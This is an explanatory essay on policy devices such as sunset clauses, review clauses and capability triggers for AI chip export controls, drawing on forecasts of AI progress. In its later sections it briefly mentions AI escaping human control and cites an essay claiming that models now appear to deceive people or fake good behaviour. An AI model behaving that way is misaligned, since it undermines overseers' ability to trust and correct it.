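# Sunset clauses, scheduled reviews and capability triggers in AI security policy

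## How security policies come to depend on forecasts of AI progress

Governments restrict trade in advanced computer chips and fund new computing capacity partly because officials expect artificial intelligence (AI) to become far more capable within a few years. A race policy is a restriction, subsidy or building programme that a government justifies by the need to stay ahead of a rival in AI. Many race policies are forecast-dependent, meaning that they do more good than harm only if a particular forecast of AI progress is roughly right. The main example is the controls on chip sales to China that the United States introduced in October 2022 and expanded in 2023 and 2024.

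The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It issues and amends the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which specify when an exporter needs a licence from BIS. For AI chips, this depends mainly on total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's computing power. The newest rule, from November 2026, requires a licence to export advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than 12 million TPP in total (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). About 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips reach that figure, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

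### The bet behind the chip controls

The officials who designed the 2022 controls acted on a theory of what drives AI progress. Many researchers then held that models improve predictably as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), a pattern known as scaling laws. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) cites the historian Chris Miller, who traces the controls to a conclusion within the National Security Council that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), credits the government with foresight because it acted shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

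Even if that theory is right, the value of delaying a rival depends on when the important advances come. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) calls this timeline debate "fundamental" in its summary of *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* and contrasts a horizon of two or three years with one of a decade or more.

The case for chip export controls is stronger if powerful AI is expected soon. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, had predicted extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027. ICLE's full brief explains that chips would matter at that point because, even after a model is trained, a country needs a great deal of hardware to run it across its economy and armed forces. China could therefore copy an American system and still lack the hardware to use it widely. Liang Wenfeng, the chief executive of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has said that his company's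 problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

Over a decade or more, China can build its own industry while American firms lose sales. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2025) points to Huawei, whose Ascend 910 chip was made in a Taiwanese factory in 2019. After US restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, where it was making a slightly better version by 2022. Nvidia reported a loss of $5.5 billion from the 2025 restrictions. Another drawback is that the less China depends on Taiwan's factories, the less it has to lose from a war over the island.

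The evidence on these drawbacks is mixed. American makers of chip-manufacturing equipment had some of their best years under the controls, according to an industry estimate quoted by ICLE. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, had planned to produce hundreds of thousands of wafers of advanced chips a month but was producing tens of thousands. The analyst Ben Thompson would drop the controls on finished chips and strengthen those on manufacturing equipment, because he thinks equipment controls slow the industry that chip controls encourage. Two parts of the same export regime can therefore depend on the forecast to different degrees.

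Let *p* be the probability that very capable AI arrives before China can do without American chips, *B* the net gain from the controls if it does, and *C* the net loss if it does not. The controls are worth having when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or equivalently when *p* > *C*/(*B* + *C*). This threshold is 10 per cent if the gain would be nine times the loss, and 50 per cent if the two are equal. Someone who expects slow progress can therefore still favour controls, and a new forecast matters to the policy only if it moves *p* across the threshold.

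Analysts also disagree about *B* and *C*, and about whether the controls work better over a short or a long timeline. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* (AGI is artificial general intelligence), Barath Harithas estimated that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. But he judged that China could gather enough chips in one place to match the largest American training runs at the time, which used about 100,000. In his view, the controls will constrain China later, as a single leading model comes to require millions of chips, perhaps by 2030. A long timeline would then strengthen the case for controls, provided that training keeps needing more chips and Chinese factories cannot supply them.

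### Three questions and eight worlds

Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, a law student who had built AI systems in the US government, tried to make such hidden assumptions explicit. Their essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026) is organized around three questions. Will AI progress accelerate toward superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or will it level off for an extended period, leaving AI powerful but uneven? Will breakthroughs be easy or hard to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or investing elsewhere and expecting to imitate later? Combining the two possible answers to each question gives eight possible worlds.

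| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main advice for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Mobilise; tighten export controls as far as enforcement allows |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Secure the lead; share access selectively with allies |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Build resilience; chip controls buy time at best |
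| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to strengthen defences and spread US systems |
| Five | Levels off | Hard | Racing | Keep controls, but do not let them hinder sales and use abroad |
| Six | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Use the comfortable lead for safety and broad prosperity |
| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Racing | Compete on adoption; controls help less and may even harm |
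| Eight | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make US and allied systems the world's default |

The stakes of delay are highest in World One. Sullivan and Feldman say Washington might in that case have to consider a second Manhattan Project, possibly with new legal authorities. They would tighten export controls "to the limits of enforceability" at every layer of the chip supply chain, and protect data centres and model weights (the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves) against theft. They also want talks with Beijing about the shared danger of losing control of AI systems, and they consider a mutual agreement to hold back plausible but fragile.

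Timing is only one of the three questions, and answering it does not settle the policy. In one version of World Three, superintelligence is near but chip controls are almost useless because China has a working alternative to American hardware. Controls can also remain valuable if progress levels off, as in World Five. The essay recommends picking the most likely world, testing each policy against it, and then asking which policies would work in several worlds and which the government could reverse. It assigns the tests to the National Security Council and the job of watching for signs of change to the intelligence agencies. It offers little on what should force a change of policy when those signs appear, beyond officials who are "prepared to recommend" one.

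### Loosening rests on a forecast too

In December 2025 President Trump announced that his administration would license sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but well short of the company's best. Sullivan called the decision "nuts". The Brookings commentary of 26 February 2026 used his framework to defend it. The commentary argued that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence were imminent and could be built only with American chips. But scaling seemed to have "hit a wall", leading models had become hard to tell apart, and the Chinese company Zhipu had built a model with comparable coding skills entirely on Chinese chips. In those circumstances, it argued, strict controls would give up the top end of the world's largest chip market and achieve little.

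If AI progress had plateaued, the plateau did not last. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal research and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) in November. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's own benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that the earlier pace may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR thought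 the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, though even 1.3 would be an acceleration.

The commentary's other premise, that high-end chips no longer decide who leads, has held up better. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of it to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) had argued in April that cleverer algorithms and widespread smuggling were already undermining the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Neither point shows that chips have stopped mattering, since the AI that speeds up research also runs on them. But a defence of the looser policy now has to rest on these arguments and can no longer assume a plateau.

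Decisions to loosen or tighten export controls can both be based on forecasts that turn out to be wrong, and either mistake has effects that outlast the policy. Chips already sent to a Chinese data centre stay there when the forecast changes, and a Chinese chip industry that has grown up behind American controls does not disappear when BIS lifts them.

### How far the forecasts disagree, and how fast they move

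The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, publishes forecasts of when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, because AI had been getting better at coding faster than they expected. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. The ranges matter more for policy than the medians. Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance to a date before June 2027 and another 10 per cent to one after October 2070.

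Within a week after METR's report came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed the work. This milestone is more demanding than the automated coder. It is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI. They interpreted METR's figures as a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent.

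Others drew different conclusions from the same news. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half, and adds that a plan that fails if events take longer is as bad as one that assumes too much time. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, rejects this kind of extrapolation altogether. He cites internal data from OpenAI and Google in which AI handles far shorter tasks in real work than the forecasts imply, and the gap is growing.

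Forecasts of AI progress have erred in both directions, so the track record does not show whether to trust the faster or the slower ones. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of events and found that most people had underestimated progress, superforecasters (people with the best records in geopolitical prediction) most of all. But *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress, overestimated the pace. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent.

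These forecasts also depend in part on policy, so a government cannot simply wait for forecasters to agree before it acts. The AI Futures dates are conditional on nobody deliberately slowing development, and Sullivan and Feldman concede that export controls affect how hard it is to catch up.

### What happens when nobody acts

ICLE recommends clear metrics and regular reassessment of the controls, which few people would oppose. It is harder to decide what should happen if the reassessment never takes place or ends in deadlock. Legal devices differ in their default, which is what happens to a policy if nobody acts. Under a sunset clause, a law, power or control ends on a set date unless someone renews it. A review clause requires officials to reassess a policy on a set date, but the policy continues if they decide nothing. A capability trigger uses a measurement instead of a date, so a policy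 starts, tightens, loosens or ends when AI reaches a stated level.

The choice of default matters because governments may not readily correct their mistakes. One reason is the ratchet effect, the claim that governments loosen emergency restrictions less than they tightened them. Another is lock-in, in which a policy becomes harder to abandon because laws, organisations, interests or investments have grown up around it. For example, a chipmaker that has planned its factories around a protected market has a reason to defend the protection even if the forecast behind it turns out to be wrong.

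There are four competing views on how to keep such policies correctable. One is that controls should expire unless Congress or the executive renews them. Another is that controls should be tied to measured AI capability, so that they change in response to evidence rather than on a fixed date. Those who prioritize speed would let the executive adjust controls, with BIS amending the EAR as conditions change. Those who distrust that discretion would set controls in statute, if necessary with a statutory freeze, which forbids an agency to loosen a control for a set period.

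## The case for controls that expire unless renewed

Opponents of an American statute need a majority in the House, a majority in the Senate and the president's signature to repeal it, or two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoes the repeal. Someone who thinks a chip control has outlived its purpose must therefore win at every stage, while someone who profits from it needs to win only once. Under a sunset clause, the control's supporters have to assemble the votes again to keep it, and either house, or a president whose veto stands, can let it lapse. Advocates of sunset clauses think supporters should bear this burden when a policy rests on a forecast, because supporters then have to show that the forecast still holds.

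A sunset also sets a date for deciding whether to renew a control, and legislators can choose one by which much of the evidence will have come in. If Congress passed a five-year control on AI chips at the end of 2026, it would have to vote again by the end of 2031 to keep it. The three AI Futures forecasters all gave earlier median dates for the automated coder, so legislators would know by then whether it had arrived or was taking longer than those forecasters had expected.

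### From Jefferson to the state sunset laws

In his *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* of 6 September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another, since the earth "belongs always to the living generation". Journal of the American Revolution's *Jefferson and Madison Letters* (2025) reprints his conclusion that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. He took the number from mortality tables. According to *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution*, he defined a generation as the time after which most of the people alive when a law passed have died.

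Jefferson's argument is about consent, so it applies to good laws as much as to mistaken ones. The modern case for sunsets owes more to his contemporaries. *Temporary Legislation* (Gersen, 2007) describes how Madison rejected the 19-year rule, partly because nobody can say where one generation ends and the next begins. But Madison sought and won an end date for the first Congress's law taxing imports. Elbridge Gerry, a member of the House, argued that without one, the president or a single chamber could block repeal. Alexander Hamilton used a related argument in *Federalist* 26 to defend the Constitution's two-year limit on army funding. He argued that legislators would have to debate the army again and vote in view of their constituents, and that the opposition would have a regular chance to warn the public.

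In the 1970s, reformers applied the idea to government agencies. The political scientist Theodore Lowi, in the 1979 edition of *The End of Liberalism*, presented sunset laws as a way to confront the absence of the rule of law and legislatures' lack of real power to impose it. Common Cause, a citizens' lobby, campaigned for such laws. Colorado passed the first in 1976, and about half the states followed. Many of these laws scheduled agencies to close unless the legislature reviewed and renewed them. Congress debated a general sunset law but never passed one. The states soon lost enthusiasm because the reviews took a lot of work and seemed to achieve little.

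### What a sunset clause has to specify

Drafters have to decide whether the control itself, the power behind it or its funding expires. The federal ban on certain assault weapons was a control that Congress passed in 1994 for ten years and then allowed to end. The authority to appoint independent counsels to investigate senior officials was a power that Congress created in 1978 for five years and renewed several times before letting it lapse. With the army, the funding expires. If a licence requirement for AI chips expires, exporters can ship them without a licence. If the power behind the requirement expires, every other rule that depends on that power is also at risk. If only the funding expires, the requirement still binds exporters, but BIS has no money to process licences or pursue smugglers.

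The interval is harder to choose. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, the main scholarly case against sunsets, points out that a law should ideally end when it starts to do more harm than good, a date that its drafters are unlikely to know. In AI policy, forecasters disagree about that date. The legal scholar Frank Fagan, whom Kysar cites, recommends a shorter interval when uncertainty is high or conditions change quickly. But a very short interval produces little new evidence and takes up legislators' time. Gersen adds that companies and lobbyists will treat a law with a long interval, such as ten years, as permanent until it nears expiry.

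A sunset clause may also need to require an evaluation, because an end date alone does not oblige anyone to study how the policy has worked. Even then, legislators can ignore the findings. Congress, for example, extended a tax credit for hiring disadvantaged workers despite extensive evidence that it had little or no effect on employers' decisions.

The last choice is the renewal procedure. Unless drafters provide otherwise, Congress must pass a new law to renew an expiring one, so a useful control can lapse because a committee didn't act in time. A bill that Senator Edward Kennedy proposed in 1979 included a safeguard against this. The president would have sent Congress recommendations on groups of agencies on a fixed schedule, and if the committees failed to act within a year, the recommendations would have gone straight to a floor vote in each house. If BIS instead put an end date in one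 of its own regulations, it could renew the rule without a vote in Congress, which would make the control much easier for its supporters to keep.

### What a second vote can add

Gersen argues that expiring and permanent laws differ formally only in their default, and that this small difference changes both what legislators know and how they bargain. The simplest gain is that legislators who decide again after five years know at least as much as they did at the start, and may know much more. Gersen limits this claim to questions that have a right answer given the facts, not conflicts of preference. Whether chip controls delay Chinese AI by months or years is a question of fact, but how much commercial loss the delay is worth depends partly on values.

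The gain also depends on how uncertain the first decision was. If Congress probably chose well the first time, a second vote adds little and gives opponents a chance to end a good law. Forecasts of AI progress have recently moved by a year or more within months, so a first decision that relies on them is likely to need correction.

Fear can distort the first decision too. People tend to judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind (the availability heuristic), so they often overestimate new and vivid risks. Some scholars would therefore slow the government down until the alarm has passed. Gersen doubts that politicians can resist public pressure that long, and notes that the alarm is sometimes justified. He would let them act at once, but only with temporary measures. A sunset keeps a law passed in alarm from becoming permanent by default, though it doesn't change what people believe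 about the risk.

Kysar objects that people also underreact. They discount evidence against what they already believe, and they give too much weight to immediate losses compared with distant ones. A chip control reduces sales now, but its benefits may arrive years later. Legislators with this bias could let the control lapse just before it mattered most. Gersen's argument is therefore stronger for controls that Congress adopts in a panic than for controls whose benefits come slowly.

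A sunset may also discourage companies from misleading legislators. A chipmaker knows more than Congress about what its Chinese customers could buy elsewhere, and it has a reason to slant what it tells legislators. If the law is permanent, the company may need to persuade a committee only once. With a sunset, it expects to face the committee again, when members can check its earlier claims and punish it for misleading them. Gersen compares this with venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can stop after each one, although he concedes that investors can usually set clearer milestones than legislators can. Kysar warns that repeated meetings may have the opposite effect, because legislators who deal with the same lobbyists every few years can come to serve them.

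Sunsets also shift power from agencies to Congress, because an agency that has drifted from what Congress intended must return for a new vote. But future Congresses lose some control over their own time. A 1992 study found that expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of about 56 per cent of committee chairs. Gersen and Kysar both think a temporary law is usually easier to pass, because opponents resist it less. A sunset may therefore help Congress adopt a control that would have failed as a permanent law, and advocates have to weigh this benefit against the loss of controls that later expire.

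### The market for renewals

Kysar's most damaging objection is that expiry dates let legislators collect campaign contributions and other favours from companies, which have to seek help again whenever a provision valuable to them nears its end. Her evidence comes from the "tax extenders", a group of tax breaks that Congress renewed for a year or two at a time. One lobbyist said that with such provisions "you always have someone who will help pay the mortgage". A member of Congress, asked why the breaks were not permanent, replied, "I'd lose all my friends!" When President Obama proposed making the credit for research spending permanent, after almost three decades of renewals, Senate Republicans asked for another extension instead.

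Sunset clauses may not increase the total that companies pay legislators, because a company will pay less for a law that lasts two years than for one that lasts twenty. Gersen finds no general reason to expect several small payments to add up to more than one large one. Kysar replies that campaign finance laws cap what a legislator can receive at one time, so payment in instalments can bring in more overall. Legislators can also threaten to repeal a permanent law, but this threat is weaker because they would have to pass a bill to carry it out, whereas a law with a sunset clause expires if they do nothing. Kysar's argument is convincing for tax breaks.

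Kysar's argument against sunsets applies less well to chip controls. Congress often gives tax breaks an end date because a shorter law has a lower official cost under its budget rules, even when everyone expects renewal. A chip control costs the Treasury little directly, so drafters have less reason to call it temporary when they intend it to last. Kysar also weakens her presumption against sunsets for emergencies and experiments, where she thinks these abuses are less likely. A control that Congress adopts because of an uncertain forecast resembles both.

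Lobbying incentives also differ. Companies that receive a tax break want Congress to renew it, whereas Nvidia and other chipmakers lose sales under an export control and would gain if it lapsed. Their lobbying makes needless controls less likely to survive, but it also endangers necessary ones. American AI developers that benefit when Chinese rivals lack chips may lobby for renewal, so legislators could raise money from both sides. For export controls, then, Kysar's objection is mainly a warning that Congress might let a necessary control lapse.

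She also says Congress can correct permanent laws when the facts change. Her example is the ban on travel to the United States by foreigners with HIV, which Congress wrote into law in 1993 and removed fifteen years later, in 2008, after scientific opinion had changed. With a five-year sunset, the ban's supporters would have needed new majorities in 1998 and 2003 to keep it.

### When a sunset shortens a bad control

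Whether a sunset removes bad policies sooner depends on how often Congress renews them. Suppose that a permanent control is no longer justified, and that Congress has the same chance *r* of repealing it each year. The control will last 1/*r* years on average. Now suppose that the control has a sunset every *T* years and that Congress renews it each time with probability *w*. If nobody repeals it between votes, it will last *T*/(1 − *w*) years on average. The sunset produces the shorter life only if

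*w* < 1 − *rT*.

With a 4 per cent yearly chance of repeal, an unjustified permanent control lasts 25 years on average. A five-year sunset shortens this only if Congress renews the control less than 80 per cent of the time. If Congress renews it 90 per cent of the time, it lasts 50 years on average, twice as long as without the sunset.

This result depends on the assumption that a sunset stops all attempts at repeal between votes. Gersen gives a reason to take this assumption seriously: opponents have little reason to spend effort repealing a law that will soon end unless Congress acts. He also notes that early repeals happen, though they seem rare. If the 4 per cent annual chance of repeal continued unchanged between votes, a sunset could only shorten the control's life.

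| Chance of renewal at each five-year vote | Average life if nobody seeks repeal between votes | Average life if the 4 per cent yearly chance of repeal continues |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 10 years | about 8 years |
| 80 per cent | 25 years | about 13 years |
| 90 per cent | 50 years | about 17 years |
| 95 per cent | 100 years | about 20 years |

The truth probably lies between the two columns. The danger is greatest where opponents save their effort for the renewal vote and then routinely lose that vote. A shorter interval seems to help, since the break-even renewal rate rises to 96 per cent with annual votes. But annual votes may also raise the renewal rate itself, because legislators have little new evidence each year and may renew out of habit.

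A sunset can also end a control that is still needed. Let *q* be the probability that the control is needed when the vote comes, and *v* the probability that Congress renews it in that case. Let *D* be the damage from a lapse and *K* the cost of keeping a needless control for another term. If nobody seeks repeal between votes, and leaving aside the chance that Congress would repeal a permanent control it still needed, the sunset is roughly worth having when

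(1 − *q*)(1 − *w* − *rT*)*K* > *q*(1 − *v*)*D*.

Suppose there is an even chance that the control is needed, and that Congress renews 95 per cent of needed controls and 50 per cent of needless ones. With the earlier values of *r* and *T*, the sunset is worth having unless a lapse does more than six times as much harm as another term of needless control. If Congress instead renews 75 per cent of needless controls, the sunset stops being worth having once a lapse does more harm than another term of needless control. The case for sunsets therefore depends on Congress being able to tell needed controls from needless ones.

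A lapse is particularly harmful for export controls because Congress cannot undo it afterwards. Congress has often let tax extenders expire and then renewed them retroactively, so taxpayers faced uncertainty but lost little else. Renewing an export control retroactively would not bring back chips that exporters had already shipped to China.

The renewal rate also depends on what law would apply if the vote failed. *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* models the process and concludes that renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept that permanent law, not on the temporary policy itself. If expiry would leave sales unrestricted, a control would therefore probably be renewed even after it had become excessive, because too few legislators would accept unrestricted sales. If a milder permanent control would apply instead, Congress could more easily let the stricter one expire,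 and a mistaken lapse would do less harm.

### A five-year sunset for AI chip controls

Gregory Meeks, a Democratic congressman from New York, proposed a sunset of this layered kind on 18 December 2025. His bill, the *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies Act* (RESTRICT Act, H.R. 6879; U.S. Congress, 2025), would add a section to the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the permanent statute behind most of the EAR. The bill would require BIS to refuse every licence to send advanced data-centre chips to companies that are based in China or certain other countries, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. This would rule out the H200 sales that President Trump had announced earlier that month. American companies that met security and ownership standards could send chips to many other destinations without a licence, as long as they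 kept ownership and control of the chips.

The whole section would expire five years after enactment. The rest of ECRA would remain in force, and BIS could still require and refuse licences for chips, so expiry would not automatically lift controls on chip sales to China. It would only end BIS's duty to refuse licences, which makes the section a five-year ban on loosening controls. After that, an administration that still wanted strict controls could keep them without a vote in Congress, and one that wanted to allow sales could begin approving licences.

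The bill also allows some correction before the five years end. After 24 months, BIS could revise the definition of an advanced chip to keep up with technology, if the change did not harm national security and BIS had consulted two congressional committees at least 30 days earlier. But the bill requires no evaluation of whether the ban has slowed Chinese AI, and it contains no special procedure to secure a vote on renewal. Congress would reach the expiry date with whatever evidence others had collected, and the section would lapse if a committee took no interest.

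The proposal has made little progress. The American Institute of Physics's bill-tracking page, *Restoring Export and Security Trade Restrictions for Integrated Circuit Technologies (RESTRICT) Act*, lists 15 Democratic co-sponsors and no Republicans. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* records no action after the bill was referred to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on the day Meeks introduced it, and PolicySoup's *RESTRICT Act* still listed it as in committee in September 2026. The bill will die unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

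## The case for tying controls to measured AI capability

The RESTRICT Act's ban on chip licences would last five years regardless of how AI developed. If progress stalled in the first year, the ban would still continue for four more, and even if very capable AI were about to arrive in the fifth, it would lapse unless Congress renewed it. Supporters of capability triggers would rather change the control when the evidence about AI capabilities changes.

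The attraction is easiest to see with a perfect trigger. In the earlier notation, where *p* is the chance that the controls prove to be needed, *B* the gain if they are and *C* the loss if they are not, a permanent control is worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* on average. A control that started only when it was going to be needed would be worth *pB*, because the country would never suffer the loss. Real triggers make mistakes. Let *m* be the probability that the trigger starts a needed control too late or never, and *f* the probability that it starts a needless one. The trigger is better than a permanent control when

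(1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*C* > *pmB*.

Suppose that *p* is one half and that the trigger starts the control in 20 per cent of the cases in which it is not needed. If the possible gain and loss are equal, the trigger is better if it misses fewer than 80 per cent of the cases in which the control is needed. If the gain is nine times the loss, the trigger can miss only about 9 per cent of those cases. Triggers therefore appeal most to people who think that needless controls do serious harm.

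Triggers can also win support from people who disagree about how fast AI will advance. In the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky argued that people need not agree that a danger is imminent, only that certain situations would call for certain precautions. A legislator who expects slow progress can vote for a strict control, believing it will never take effect.

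### Planning for assumptions that may fail

The method behind capability triggers comes from military planning. Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed it for the US Army, which was trying to plan up to 30 years ahead as the Cold War ended. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), planners start with an existing plan and list the assumptions whose failure would force major changes to it. They then look for plausible events that could make each assumption fail. For each weak assumption, they define signposts, which are events or thresholds that clearly show the assumption becoming more or less likely to fail. They also choose shaping actions to try to keep the assumption true, and hedging actions to prepare the organisation in case it fails.

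The chip controls assume that China cannot replace American chips before very capable AI arrives. Chinese output of advanced chips would be one signpost of whether that assumption still holds. Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment would be a shaping action to help keep it true, and stronger defences against Chinese AI would be a hedge in case it fails.

In one of RAND's examples, the oil company Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field. The investment assumed high gas prices, which depended partly on an informal European limit on Soviet gas and oil. Shell's planners reasoned that political reform in Moscow could end the limit, and they identified people who might lead such reform, including Mikhail Gorbachev. Without waiting for that signpost, Shell worked to make the platform cheaper and avoided paying high prices for other companies' oil fields. When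 oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half the price of six months earlier. This is a single success, chosen afterwards, and Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing done in the short term can prove that a planning method works.

RAND later adapted the method for Dutch ministries planning the future of civil aviation. Its 1997 report, *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Civil Aviation Policymaking*, added triggers for contingency plans and limits beyond which officials should reassess the whole policy. Walker, Rahman and Cave (2001) made the general case for such "adaptive" policies, arguing that governments will change their policies anyway as they learn more, so they should plan for those changes at the outset instead of improvising each time.

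*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes signposts, the information officials track, from triggers, the values at which they take an action chosen in advance. That action may protect the policy, correct it, exploit an opportunity or start a full reassessment. Planners also ask under what conditions a policy would stop meeting its objectives, then use scenarios to estimate when those conditions might arrive. In a simplified study of the Rhine delta, the paper estimates that existing water management would suffice for about 30 years and that improvements could add another ten. If the climate changes faster than expected, the condition stays the same but is reached sooner.

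An analyst can likewise say that chip controls will stop working once China makes enough good chips of its own, even without knowing what year that will be. But the Dutch scenarios had the sea rising by 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100, which leaves decades to notice a change and respond, while AI policymakers may have only months.

### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has six parts. The table gives two hypothetical triggers for chip sales to China. Both use an AI model's time horizon as the indicator. This is the length of the tasks the model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human.

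| Part | Trigger that tightens | Trigger that loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Time horizon of the best AI models | Time horizon of the best AI models |
| Threshold | Two working weeks | Less than one doubling in two years |
| Who measures | Evaluators outside the AI companies | Evaluators outside the AI companies |
| Who declares it met | BIS, within 30 days | BIS, within 30 days |
| Action | BIS refuses all licences for advanced chips | BIS considers licences case by case |
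| Condition for reversal | Chinese factories can supply equivalent chips | The time horizon doubles within a year |

A good indicator is unambiguous and hard to fake. Army planners struggled to find an unambiguous indicator for a scenario in which the United Nations replaced the United States as the world's main peacekeeper. Even if the UN stepped into three of the next four conflicts, they could not be sure that the change had happened. Signposts for new weapons were clearer because an observer can see a demonstration or a deployment. AI capability looks more like the weapons case, although researchers dispute how well current tests measure what models can do. Faking is also a concern, since a chipmaker would gain if measured capability were low, while an AI developer that wants its Chinese rivals kept short of chips would gain if it were high.

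The trigger for controls has to be set below the level of capability that the government fears. *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea level rise* (2018), a New Zealand study of flooding, distinguishes between an early signal, a trigger and a harmful threshold. The signal warns that the trigger is approaching, the trigger starts the change of policy, and the change must take effect before the sea reaches the threshold.

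Measuring an AI capability and declaring that it has crossed a threshold are different jobs. Dewar and colleagues recommend giving monitoring to whichever organisation is best placed to do it, even if another organisation made the plan. Outside evaluators of AI depend on what companies will show them and let them publish, as METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic illustrates. Declaring a threshold met is a legal decision, and officials who dislike the consequences can always ask for more evidence. A 2024 treaty proposal, *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, would let government AI safety institutes decide when AI had come too close to escaping human control. One reader objected that this left the crucial details for later.

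People may also stop finding a capability alarming once they have lived with it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists conditions for a pause that someone might have written in 2020, such as AI that appears to deceive people or fakes good behaviour. The essay argues that AI models have now met or nearly met all of them, yet companies have not paused. No company had actually committed to these conditions, but the example is a reason to fix the threshold before AI comes close to it.

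A trigger that creates only a duty to reconsider works like a review clause. Aviation regulators use a stronger default for the software tools that help to certify aircraft systems. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) explains that a tool loses its approval when its operating environment changes, unless the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. A chip trigger could use the same default, so that existing licences lapse at the threshold unless the exporter shows that a sale is still safe.

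The best AI models rarely get worse, so a control that began at a two-week time horizon and ended when the horizon fell below two weeks would in practice be permanent. The condition for ending it has to be based on something that can reverse, such as China's dependence on American chips.

### How early a trigger has to act

Dewar and colleagues offer a test for whether an action can wait. Planners who expect a warning ask whether it will come early enough for the action to work. Those who expect none ask whether the action could still work after the assumption had failed. If the answer is no, they should consider acting now.

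Controls on chips may take between one and two and a half years to affect Chinese AI, because a company may need 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to develop a model with them. The delay is shorter if the company wants the chips to run existing models. Controls on chipmaking equipment take longer. China lost access to the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips, in 2019, and the effect on the chipmaker SMIC was apparent by about 2023. Equipment controls adopted in 2025 might begin to affect Chinese AI around 2030. All these lags are rough estimates.

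Let *H* be the level of capability that the government wants to forestall, *L* the time that the control takes to work, and *d* the time in which the indicator doubles. If growth is steady, the trigger can be no higher than

*H* / 2^(*L*/*d*).

If a control takes effect 18 months after its trigger is reached, and the indicator doubles every four months, the indicator will double four and a half times in that time. The trigger must therefore be set at about 1/23 of the level the control is meant to prevent. If the indicator doubles every seven months, the trigger can be set at about 1/6 of that level.

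| Time for the control to work | Highest trigger if the indicator doubles every 4 months | Highest trigger if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1/8 | about 1/3 |
| 18 months | about 1/23 | about 1/6 |
| 24 months | 1/64 | about 1/11 |
| 60 months | about 1/33,000 | about 1/380 |

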